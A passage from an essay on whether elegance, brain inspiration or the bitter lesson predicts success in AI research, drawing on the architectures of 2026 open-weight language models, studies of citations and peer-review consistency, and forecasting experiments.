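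Simplicity predicted success better than mathematical elegance did. Of the five designs with a notable theory, four have either a method that is simple in at least some settings or a secure niche, but only diffusion and Muon are used in leading models. Both are easy to program and run well on ordinary processors. RMS normalisation and gated activations are also used in leading models, with hardly any theory behind them.

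The success of the two small changes in the table doesn't show that simplicity is a strong predictor. They were included because they succeeded, and most of the ideas that failed in the tests by Narang and by Zhao were small changes too. The cases do suggest that a beautiful theory rarely makes up for a method that takes a lot of compute to run. Following a theory in every detail can also hurt results. Ho and colleagues would have got much worse pictures if they had kept the weighting that diffusion theory prescribed.

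## What current language models are made of

A controlled test examines one idea at a time, but developers of a large language model have to choose dozens of ideas that work together, and a bad choice can ruin a very expensive training run. Their finished designs show which ideas they decided to keep.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so this section relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table describes four from 2026, using the fact sheets in Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* and DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

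| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Large 4 (Mistral) | V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.8 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 125 billion, plus lookup tables |
| Weights active for each token | 104 billion | 52 billion | 49 billion | 6 billion |
| Attention layers | 69 linear, 24 sparse | 72 sparse | 61 sparse or heavily compressed | 36 linear, 12 sparse |
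| Position encoding | None | Rotary in three layers out of four | Rotary, on part of each vector | Rotary |
| Residual connections | Attention over earlier layers | No change listed | Several mixed streams | Four gated branches |

### Residual connections and normalisation

In an ordinary stack of layers, each layer's output replaces its input. A residual connection adds the two together:

x ← x + F(x),

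where x is the signal and F is the layer's calculation. Suppose F multiplies any small change in x by 0.1. After 20 ordinary layers the change has shrunk to 10⁻²⁰ of its original size, so backpropagation gives the early layers almost no information about how to improve. With residual connections each layer multiplies the change by 1.1, and it ends up 6.7 times as large.

Kaiming He and three colleagues introduced residual connections in 2015, after finding that a 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one even on its own training images. The extra layers could have matched the shallower network's error by copying their input, but training didn't find that solution. A residual layer adds what it computes to its input, so it copies the input whenever it computes zero. Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio pointed out a resemblance to the loops in the visual cortex in 2016, too late for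 their observation to have motivated the design.

Three of the four models have replaced the simple sum with something more complicated. DeepSeek carries several parallel versions of the signal, called streams, and mixes them at each layer using a table of weights. Training was often unstable when DeepSeek stacked many such layers, so V4 allows no negative weights in the table and makes every row and column add up to 1. If two streams hold 10 and 0, and each keeps 70% of its value and passes 30% to the other, they become 7 and 3, which still total 10. If the rows and columns added up to 1.1, the total would grow more than 300-fold over 61 layers. The solution is elegant, but DeepSeek adopted it to make training stable.

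In Kimi's version, each layer takes a weighted average of what earlier blocks of layers produced, with attention setting the weights. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, wanted to keep the contributions of individual layers from being diluted in a growing sum. Moonshot AI's interactive explainer, *Attention Residuals*, also offers a more elegant argument, a "time–depth duality" in which the new design replaces recurrence across layers with attention, as transformers did across words. The benefit is small but consistent, and the design adds about 4% overhead in training and 2% in running the model, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

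Normalisation keeps the size of the signals steady. RMS normalisation divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For (1, 7), the square root is 5, so the result is (0.2, 1.4). The vector (10, 70) gives the same result. The network then multiplies each entry by a learned scale.

Modern normalisation methods began in 2015 with batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy designed to speed up training. They thought training was slow because each layer's inputs keep shifting as the earlier layers change. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that this shift had little to do with the benefit, but people kept using the method. Ioffe and Szegedy also found that batch normalisation made AlexNet's brain-inspired response normalisation unnecessary.

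Developers settle many of the remaining details by trial and error. In attention residuals, normalisation stops large signals from automatically getting more weight, but the learned scale can partly undo this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the developers kept the scale anyway because their model did better with it.

### Rotary position encoding

The attention formula compares words without regard to their order, so most models add information about position. Rotary encoding takes the numbers in each query and key in pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the word's position. Suppose the angle is 10° per position, and a query and a key both start as (1, 0). At positions 8 and 2 they point at 80° and 20°, and their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At positions 108 and 102 the result is also 0.5, because the effect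 of the turning depends only on the distance between the words. Real models turn different pairs at different speeds to represent both short and long distances.

Rotary position embedding is the component of current language models that comes most directly from mathematics. Jianlin Su and colleagues derived it in 2021. They started with the property they wanted, that the attention score between two tokens should depend on their positions only through the distance between them, and solved for a function that had it.

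Developers have been cutting back on position encoding. DeepSeek rotates only 64 numbers in each vector. Because its keys also serve as values, it has to rotate the outputs backwards to cancel an unwanted trace of absolute position. Mistral leaves out position encoding in every fourth layer. Kimi K3 dropped it entirely, which Raschka believes is a first for a model near the frontier, and K3.1 Pro also omits it. Word order still affects these two models because each word can attend only to earlier ones and the linear layers process the text in sequence.

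### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts replaces the large network inside a transformer layer with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, runs the few with the highest scores, and sums their outputs, weighted by score. Kimi K3.1 Pro runs 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, plus two that are always on, so it uses only 3.7% of its weights for each token.

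A router tends to favour experts that are already good, which then get more training and become even better. Developers therefore add corrections that spread the work more evenly. In V4's first few layers, DeepSeek uses a fixed formula instead of a trained router to choose experts based on the token's identification number.

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991 so that learning one kind of case would interfere less with learning another. Noam Shazeer and colleagues, including Hinton, introduced the modern version in 2017 to give networks far more weights with hardly any more arithmetic per example.

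### Sparse and linear attention

Ordinary attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. The model also stores a key and a value for every earlier word. Few developers still use attention in its original form. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 fact sheets and finds the original form in three models and no attention at all in one.

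All four models use some form of sparse attention, which skips most of the comparisons between tokens. In Kimi K3.1 Pro's sparse layers, a small scoring network ranks the earlier tokens, and the full calculation uses at most the top 2,048, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. Some layers of DeepSeek's V4 merge each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry and then select among the entries. Other layers merge much larger groups and attend to every entry. At a million tokens, these changes and less precise arithmetic reduce V4-Pro's computation per token to 27% of its predecessor's and its stored keys and values to 10%.

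Linear attention stores no growing list. It keeps a table S of fixed size, which turns a key into a value, and updates it after each token:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here k and v are the new key and value, Sk is the value the table currently returns for k, and β sets the size of the correction. Suppose the table returns 10 for a key of length 1, and the new value for that key is 4. After the update, the table will return 4 if β = 1 and 7 if β = 0.5. Simply adding the new value to the old one would give 14. Kimi's version, introduced in *Kimi Linear*, also lets different parts of the table fade at different rates.

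A table of fixed size can't hold everything in a long text, so developers keep some full-range layers, which can look back at individual words. About a quarter of the attention layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next are full-range. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same median share across seven models from 2026.

Linear attention is a form of recurrence, a relatively brain-like feature that the transformer dropped in 2017. The return of recurrence makes the transformer weaker evidence against the brain-inspiration heuristic. But developers brought recurrence back to save memory and time, after finding ways to train it on many words in parallel.

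### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training has two main stages. DeepSeek first trained V4-Pro to predict the next token in 33 trillion tokens of text. In the 2018 paper on the first GPT model, Alec Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues justified this kind of pretraining by noting that text labelled for a particular task is scarce, while ordinary text is plentiful.

DeepSeek then trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, and finally trained one model to imitate them all. During reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the better answers more likely. If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is weighted by 0.75 and each of the others by −0.25, before rescaling.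 The average replaces a second network that would have to learn to predict rewards, as in temporal-difference learning. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning after pretraining, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), its report on the model from which it built K3.1 Pro.

### Counting the motives

The next table classifies each component by the motive its inventors gave at the time. The last column gives another classification where there is a reasonable case for one.

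| Component | Reason given | Category | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of artificial neurons | Modelling nerve cells | Brain | |
| Backpropagation | Training the inner layers | Engineering need | |
| Attention | One vector couldn't hold a sentence | Engineering need | |
| Sparse attention | Cost of long texts | Engineering need | |
| Linear attention | Cost of long texts | Engineering need | Brain |
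| Rotary position encoding | Scores that depend only on distance | Mathematical beauty | |
| Residual connections | Deep networks trained badly | Engineering need | |
| Normalisation | Slow training | Engineering need | Brain |
| Mixture of experts | Interference; later, more weights for the same compute | Engineering need | Brain |
| Gated activation | None for the version chosen | Trial and error | |
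| Muon | Treating weights as a matrix | Mathematical beauty | Engineering need |
| Next-token pretraining | Plenty of unlabelled text | Engineering need | Brain |
| Reinforcement learning | Learning from rewards, as animals do | Brain | Engineering need |

Eight of the 13 entries came from engineering need, two each from the brain and mathematical beauty, and one from trial and error. Not every model uses every component. V4-Pro, for example, has no linear attention. Of the reports on these models, only DeepSeek's confirms the use of Muon, although Moonshot used a version of it for an earlier model (*Kimi K2*, 2025).

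Anywhere from one to six of the entries could be credited to brain inspiration. Reinforcement learning counts only if animal behaviour does, and the method DeepSeek uses is some distance from any animal experiment. Linear attention has a real claim to biological origins. In 2016 Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues argued for a similar fast-changing memory because synapses change at many different speeds. However, the papers that turned the idea into a substitute for attention were about reducing computation. In 1991 Jacobs and Jordan worked with Andrew Barto on a mixture of experts that learned to separate what an object is from where it is, a division that neuroscientists had found in the visual system. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist, trained a small network to predict the next word as part of his research on how minds handle language. Normalisation has the weakest claim, since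 its only link to the brain is through response normalisation, which it made redundant.

Muon's classification is doubtful because its designers cared about speed as well as theory. The engineering category is also bigger than it should be, because machine learning papers are expected to give a practical reason for an idea, wherever it came from.

A component's name isn't a reliable guide to its designers' motives either. DeepSeek's smaller V4.1-Flash has a memory module called Engram, neuroscientists' word for the trace an experience leaves in the brain. The module is a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, and its name is partly a pun on "n-gram", the usual term for such a sequence.

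### How the count depends on grain

The result depends heavily on how finely one divides the model. If a language model is described as "a network of simple units that learns from experience", it has a single component, which is credited to the brain. If it is divided into 13 components, about a seventh of them are. DeepSeek's report describes a dozen or so smaller parts, such as a window of recent tokens, a term that lets attention settle on nothing, and a way to combine attention's outputs with less computation. The reasons it gives for them are mostly about efficiency and stability, and none refers to the brain.

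When David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation in 1986, they wrote that it was not a plausible model of how brains learn. Brains inspired the idea that a network could learn from experience, but the procedure that made this work came from calculus.

Elegance also fares better in the broad design of these models than in the details. Predicting the next token is about as simple as a training goal can be, and the same basic design works for text, images and code. The details are messy. For example, DeepSeek's engineers had to write special code to keep their design from being split into hundreds of small operations.

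The right level of detail for judging a heuristic is the one at which researchers make their choices. In 1986, researchers were still deciding whether to work on neural networks at all, and inspiration from the brain led to a good choice. A researcher who joins one of these companies in 2026 has to choose between, say, two ways of mixing residual streams, and the brain has so far been little help with that kind of choice. Sutskever's claim is about ideas for a new kind of system, which fall somewhere between these two levels of detail, so neither the 100% nor the zero applies directly to his claim.

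### Missing failures and copied successes

A list of ideas that survived contains no failed ones, so it can't give a likelihood ratio. The four models aren't four independent tests either, because developers copy one another. Three of them use DeepSeek's sparse attention, but only DeepSeek invented it, and Mistral and Moonshot adopted versions of it. Closed models may also be built differently. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best of them, and nobody outside those companies knows how much of the gap comes from design.

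The results of the census also depend on when it is taken. The Universal Transformer's repeated layers did badly in Narang's careful tests, which seemed to rule out the idea. Five years later, it has partly come back. GLM-5.4, a model of about 750 billion weights from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, and smaller models from NVIDIA and others also loop their layers.

### What the bitter lesson would have picked

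On this list, the bitter lesson does better than either elegance or brain inspiration. At least four components were introduced with explicit arguments about computation: sparse attention, linear attention, mixture of experts, and the transformer's form of attention, which made training parallel. DeepSeek's argument is close to Sutton's. According to its report, the amount of computation ordinary attention requires limits how much a model can gain from reasoning for longer, so a more efficient version makes room for more computation. Next-token pretraining and reinforcement learning also fit the bitter lesson because they are general learning methods, although pretraining on text raises the problem of human knowledge that Rogers identified.

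Sutton's lesson would have been half right about rotary encoding, a piece of built-in structure that Kimi's developers found they could do without but that the other three models still have. It would have been wrong, so far, about the window of recent tokens. DeepSeek added this window partly because nearby words are usually more relevant, and Sutton expects building in that kind of human knowledge about language to hinder progress. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next goes further and has 51 billion weights in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, a unit borrowed from twentieth-century statistical language models.

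Sutton's lesson also doesn't help much with the choices these developers faced. DeepSeek's mixed streams and Kimi's attention over layers are both general and learned, and both work in models with more than a trillion weights, so the lesson gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

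## Statistical studies of papers and of researchers' forecasts

Case histories and lists of surviving components both depend on what someone chose to include. Researchers can rely less on such choices by drawing papers at random or testing forecasts on hundreds of ideas at once. These studies can help show whether papers in the spirit of the bitter lesson do better than others, and whether experts can predict at all which ideas will succeed. If they can't, it is hard to justify strong confidence in one's own research taste, of any kind.

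### Bitter-lesson scores for computer vision papers

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) randomly sampled about 200 papers from each year of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. Three language models scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five dimensions: learning over hand-engineering, search over heuristics, ability to scale with computation, generality, and "favoring fundamental principles". Yousefi and Collins then tested, for each year, how well the sum of the five scores predicted the logarithm of a paper's citations.

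In 12 of the 20 years, the total score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations. It explained the most in 2015 (17%), followed by 2016 and 2017 (13% each). (Yousefi and Collins write that it passed 15% in some later years, but in their table only 2015 did.) In 2015, each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. This association had disappeared by 2021, but in 2024 the total explained 9% of the variation. Deep learning was taking over computer vision in the peak years, so the scores may mainly reflect which papers used deep learning.

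The separate dimensions support Sutton only in part. Scalability had a positive coefficient in all 20 years, meaning that more scalable papers got more citations when the other four scores were equal, and the effect was statistically significant in nine of those years. But search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, had a negative coefficient every year from 2013 to 2023. The coefficient for learning went from +0.62 in 2022 to −0.62 in 2024, which is unlikely to reflect a real change in computer vision. The dimensions overlap so much that a regression can't separate their effects reliably, as Yousefi and Collins warn.

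The fifth dimension is the closest to elegance and brain inspiration. A paper scores 10 if it rests entirely on principles of mathematics and computation, and 0 if it concentrates on imitating human or biological intelligence. Scores closer to biology were associated with more citations in 19 of the 20 years, and the association was statistically significant in seven. In 2009 each point towards biology was associated with 88% more citations. That figure is worthless as evidence for brain inspiration, because the three models hardly agreed on which papers deserved which score. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.18 on this dimension and between 0.57 and 0.69 on the others. A second measure of agreement was close to zero. Yousefi and Collins suspect that nearly every paper scored high, which would leave little variation for the models to agree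 on.

The scale would be a poor one even if the models had agreed, because it puts elegance at one end and the brain at the other. Its examples of fundamental principles include Occam's razor and minimum description length, which are formal versions of simplicity. A paper with both qualities, the kind Sutskever says he looks for, would score somewhere in the middle, as would a paper with neither.

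Hindsight weakens the whole study, including the dimensions on which the models agreed. The models scored the papers in 2024, after training on text that discusses many of the famous ones, so a model may rate a method as scalable because its training text described people later scaling it. The criteria also come from a 2019 essay, written after most of these papers had succeeded or failed.

Citations are also a doubtful measure of success, because papers get cited for covering popular topics, providing useful datasets or introducing methods that make convenient baselines. Researchers have cited the 2017 capsule paper thousands of times, but no leading model uses capsules. Yousefi and Collins counted the newest papers' citations in July 2024, about a month after the conference. Every paper in the sample had passed peer review, so the ideas that failed completely are missing here as well.

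### AI's citations to other fields

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a large database of papers to track AI's references to other fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. A fall in citations is weak evidence that a source was useless, so a trend like this gives little support to the view that AI has outgrown the study of minds and brains.

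One reason is that neuroscience's share of references can fall even as the number of references to it grows. Suppose AI papers contain 1,000 references a year, 100 of them to neuroscience, and decades later they contain 50,000 a year, 1,000 of them to neuroscience. The number has grown tenfold, but the share has dropped from 10% to 2%. Another reason is that researchers stop citing the ideas they have absorbed most completely. Hardly anyone who trains a network in 2026 cites McCulloch and Pitts for the artificial neuron. Researchers cite the last few papers they built on, which count as computer science.

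A citation doesn't prove influence either. Experience replay was already in use when DeepMind began calling it biologically inspired, but a count of references would have shown this as new influence from neuroscience.

### How well conference reviewers pick papers

The best evidence on expert judgement comes from the NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS). In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but both accepted only 22 of the same papers. That overlap is about half, compared with about a quarter if the committees had chosen at random. Cortes and Lawrence also estimated that, after correcting for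 harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in scores was personal opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another large conference, would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers. That estimate may be slightly too low, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it made reviewers look more consistent than they were.

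Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly but still choose badly. To measure accuracy, they compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had seven years later (on a logarithmic scale). The correlation was 0.05 (indistinguishable from zero) for the 414 accepted papers and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers they could trace.

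They conclude that reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not at recognising good ones. Part of this difference could be a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken correlations. Still, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Among the accepted papers, two other ratings correlated somewhat more strongly with citations. Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about a paper that expresses its core idea clearly. A clear core idea somewhat resembles an elegant one, so this is faint support for the elegance heuristic. But a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation,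 and clear writing can explain the correlation as well as elegance can.

These reviewers also had an easier job than a researcher deciding what to try, because the papers they read already contained the results.

### Forecasts of results and citations

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, set a harder test by hiding the results. They described two competing ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. (This is Jiaxin Wen, not the Wen of the optimizer study.) Other researchers have used citations as the outcome. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to pick the more cited of two papers. Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, trained a small network to rank papers by future citations, using only the title, abstract and date. In the most recent test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe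 and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed experiments on open problems. In a separate part, models predicted the scores of planned experiments.

| Task | Forecaster | Sample | Result | Level without skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two ideas won on more benchmarks (Wen and colleagues) | Trained system | 1,585 pairs | 77.0% | 25% to 50% |
| The same, harder pairs | Trained system | 45 pairs | 64.4% | 25% to 50% |
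| The same, harder pairs | Human experts, majority vote | 45 pairs | 48.9% | 50% |
| Which of two papers had more citations (Tong and colleagues) | Trained model | 1,000 pairs | 82.7% | 25% to 50% |
| Ranking papers by five-year citations (Li and Jacobson) | Trained network | Papers from early 2021 | Rank correlation 0.62 | 0 |
| Ranking papers by two-year citations (Li and Jacobson) | Trained network | 62,555 papers | Rank correlation 0.58 | 0 |
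| Score of a planned experiment (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Recent language models | 1,173 experiments | Error of about 0.4 | 0.61 |
| Designing experiments (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 8 tasks | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert | None; the best expert is 1 |

The range of 25% to 50% comes from how Wen's and Tong's teams scored answers. They showed the model each pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25% on average. One that guesses at random but picks the same item in both orders would average 50%, and one that always picks the item shown first would score zero. One small untrained model in Tong's test scored 5.3%.

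Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and assigned five of them to each topic. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs, while the trained system was right on 29. Even when Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers, accuracy reached only 60%. The experts also didn't agree with one another much. Each matched the majority vote 75% of the time, but the majority includes the expert's own vote, so five people flipping coins would each match their majority 69% of the time.

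With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and the system's from 50% to 77%. The pairs were also harder than most, since the system did much worse on them than on the full set. The experts may well have some skill that this test was too small to detect, but they probably could not predict two out of three of these comparisons correctly. They spent only about nine minutes on each.

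Wen and colleagues also looked at mathematical complexity. This is as close as any of these studies comes to elegance, though complexity isn't the same thing and some people would call it the opposite. The researchers selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, and found that the experts often expected it to win. This shows that the experts favoured impressive mathematics, but not that this preference is wrong on average, because anyone who leans towards complex ideas will do badly on pairs chosen this way.

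To settle whether more mathematical ideas tend to win, we would need to know the share of all pairs in which the more mathematical idea won. Wen and colleagues had a language model work out such shares for hundreds of features, but they used them only to select features with shares between 25% and 75%. Mathematical complexity was among those they kept, so it could predict success fairly well, predict failure fairly well, or predict neither.

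The system's success suggests that descriptions of ideas contain information about how well they work. The same model, GPT-4.1, scored only about 51% before it was trained on 6,000 older pairs. The system did about as well when the older idea was better, which suggests it wasn't just picking the newer idea because published papers usually report that the new method won. It also scored 63.6% on pairs from unpublished projects, but there were only 33 of these, too few to rule out luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result from 11,488 pairs, with small trained models beating much larger untrained ones.

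The citation forecasts look more accurate, partly because the task is easier. In each of Tong and colleagues' test pairs, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. Li and Jacobson ranked every paper, including those with similar citation counts, and their rank correlation of 0.62 corresponds to putting roughly 72% of random pairs in the right order. Some of that accuracy comes from recognising the field, since they deliberately didn't adjust for differences in citation rates between fields, whereas Tong and colleagues matched papers by field and date.

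The citation models seem to have learned to predict popularity. Tong's best model, trained only on citations, also correctly picked which of two papers got more attention online about 86% of the time. Li and Jacobson used their network to choose among research proposals written by a language model. Another language model rated the chosen proposals as more significant than unselected ones, but no more novel or technically sound.

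*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often language models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The researchers had first discussed their disagreements, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the test measures agreement with experts rather than how well anyone predicted outcomes.

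Jaffe and Sherburn's test uses real outcomes and makes the most demanding comparison. They define research taste as choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and test the last two. The same coding agent did all the programming, so only the quality of the decisions varied. A model counted as twice as efficient if it reached the same score as the best human attempt in half the computing time. Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient, but this figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

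The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run. These experts succeeded by measuring how far they could trust their data, which is almost the reverse of relying on a top-down belief.

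In the forecasting part, an error of 1 equals the typical change between one experiment and the next in the same project. Using the last score as the forecast gives an error of 0.61, and random variation makes it impossible to get below about 0.21. Recent models' errors are about halfway between these two figures. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't give people this test, so the results don't show how well experts would do.

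TasteVal also provides little evidence about new kinds of idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature, nor did any human submission. The winning entries mostly combined known methods well, whereas Sutskever was talking about what to believe when nobody has a working method yet.

### A study that would test the heuristics

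No one in these studies rated ideas for elegance or likeness to the brain before the results were known. A future study could do this by having researchers submit ideas with their reasons for expecting them to work. Other experts, who had seen no results, would give each idea separate ratings for simplicity, mathematical beauty, likeness to the brain and ability to use more compute. The organisers would publish the ratings, then test every idea against a matched baseline and report all the failures.

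A pilot should first check whether experts agree on which ideas are elegant. If their ratings agreed as little as those of Yousefi and Collins's three models on the fifth dimension, a reliable average would require about 40 raters per idea. Moderate disagreement would be manageable, but a reliability of 0.5 would still roughly double the number of ideas required.

The table shows the approximate sample sizes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, assuming perfectly reliable ratings. The first two rows also assume that 10% of ideas succeed and 20% are brain-inspired, as in the invented field used earlier.

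| Effect to detect | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 2.25 | 330 ideas |
| Likelihood ratio of 1.5 | 1,660 ideas |
| The more elegant idea wins 60% of comparisons | 190 pairs |
| The more elegant idea wins 55% of comparisons | 780 pairs |

Researchers could test whether elegance or brain inspiration predicts success with little new work by using the 1,585 pairs of ideas that Wen and colleagues have already checked. Experts who hadn't read the papers would judge which idea in each pair was more elegant and which was more like the brain. That is enough pairs to detect an effect even if the more elegant idea won only 55% of the time. If a fifth of the ideas are brain-inspired, only about 500 pairs would contain exactly one brain-inspired idea, which is enough to detect a win rate of about 56% for those ideas. The study would still leave out unpublished ideas.

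The full version used to be too expensive. Experts in an earlier project, whose results Wen and colleagues reused, needed an average of 103 hours to carry out each idea, or about 34,000 hours for 330 ideas. In TasteVal, a complete run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing. At that price, testing 1,660 ideas would cost less than half a million dollars. Tests that small would miss any idea that works only at large scale, so the organisers would have to repeat some tests with much bigger models.

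Sutskever also claims that elegance is a reason to persist with an idea after it fails, and the same study could test that. The organisers would give every idea that failed its first test the same amount of extra debugging, done by people who don't know how the idea was rated. If he is right, the ideas rated elegant should recover more often than the others. Detecting a difference between recovery rates of 20% and 10% would take about 400 failed ideas, half of them rated elegant.

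## Theoretical reasons why elegance or the brain might predict success

Nobody has yet run such a study, so part of the case for either heuristic has to come from theory. There are serious arguments that simple rules are more reliable, that experienced researchers acquire good taste, and that the brain is worth copying. But most of them support something other than picking research projects by elegance or likeness to the brain.

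### Simplicity in a learned rule

The most precise argument for simplicity comes from learning theory. Suppose a program learns a rule for classifying images from n independent examples, and the rule takes L bits to write down in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With L = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.06. If the rule gets 10% of the training examples wrong, we can be 95% confident that it will get no more than about 16% of new ones wrong. With L = 1,000, the term is 0.19. When L is more than about 29,000 bits (just under four kilobytes), the term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless.

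The proof starts with a single rule chosen in advance, which has a probability of at most e^(−2nε²) of looking better on the training examples than it really is by ε or more. Searching through many rules gives a program more chances to find one that looks good by luck, but there are at most 2ᴸ rules of L bits, so short rules offer few chances. The proof allows each L-bit rule a risk of δ/2ᴸ. These risks add up to at most δ if no rule's description is the beginning of another's. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ/2ᴸ and solving for ε gives the added term.

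None of this carries over to a research proposal that looks simple to people. L is the length of the rule the program learns, whereas an elegant proposal is a short description of how to train the program. The attention formula fits on one line, but a trained transformer can have billions of weights. The bound also limits only the gap between training error and error on new examples, so a very short rule, such as one that calls every picture a cat, can still have a high training error. The code also has to be fixed in advance, for the same reason that the scoring rules require people to classify an idea before seeing its result, but what counts as short for a person depends on the concepts that person already has.

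The same mathematics also weakens the argument that insisting on elegance protects a field from selecting lucky ideas when it tries a huge number and keeps whatever scores best. Choosing the best of 100 million models takes only about 27 bits, which adds about 0.03 to the bound on a test set of 10,000 images. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) makes this point and cites evidence that the best image models kept almost the same ranking on new test sets. Trial and error on a decent benchmark is therefore less likely to select lucky ideas than it might seem, provided the baselines are fair.

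That paper recommends very flexible models with a soft preference for simple solutions, instead of hard constraints such as weight sharing or built-in symmetry. On this view, the solution a network learns should be simple, but the network's design need not be elegant. Nobody can yet tell from a design which solutions the network will favor. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), researchers have no precise way to compare architectures except by testing them, and matching one to a dataset is still largely trial and error.

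### Taste as a record of past successes

Taste might also predict success because researchers learned it from what worked. James McAllister called this process the aesthetic induction in *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996). A scientific community values each property of its theories, such as symmetry or being easy to visualise, in proportion to the success of the theories that have had it. If symmetric theories keep succeeding, scientists come to find symmetry beautiful. McAllister doesn't think this guarantees any link between beauty and truth. But if there is a lasting link, a community that learns this way should eventually find it.

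Taste of this kind is slow to adjust when a field changes. Suppose 16 of a field's last 20 symmetric ideas succeeded, but after a change only two in ten do. After ten more ideas, 18 out of 30 will have succeeded. Researchers who go by that record will expect symmetric ideas to succeed 60% of the time, three times the current rate.

McAllister describes a scientific revolution as a break with an aesthetic tradition, made by scientists who care more about the evidence than about that tradition. He counts Kepler's ellipses and quantum theory as revolutionary, but not relativity or Copernicus's theory, which returned to older principles. He finds that taste also lags behind in architecture, where the first designs to make full use of a new material often look ugly to people whose taste comes from buildings made with older materials.

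Machine learning around 2000 fits this description fairly well. Convex methods with guarantees had a good record, and people whose taste came from that record undervalued neural networks. Sutskever developed his taste during a long run of success for large networks trained by simple rules, so it is probably informative about ideas of that sort. But he now expects the field to move from an age of scaling to an age of research. If he is right, the aesthetic induction predicts that his taste will become less reliable as he comes to depend on it more.

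Some preferences do seem to survive every scientific revolution. People have preferred simple theories to complicated ones since ancient Greece. McAllister accounts for this by separating the degree of simplicity, which scientists may have empirical reasons to want, from the form of simplicity, which is a matter of taste and changes with the track record of past theories. For example, two researchers can both want the simplest network but disagree about whether that means the fewest kinds of parts, the fewest weights or the shortest program.

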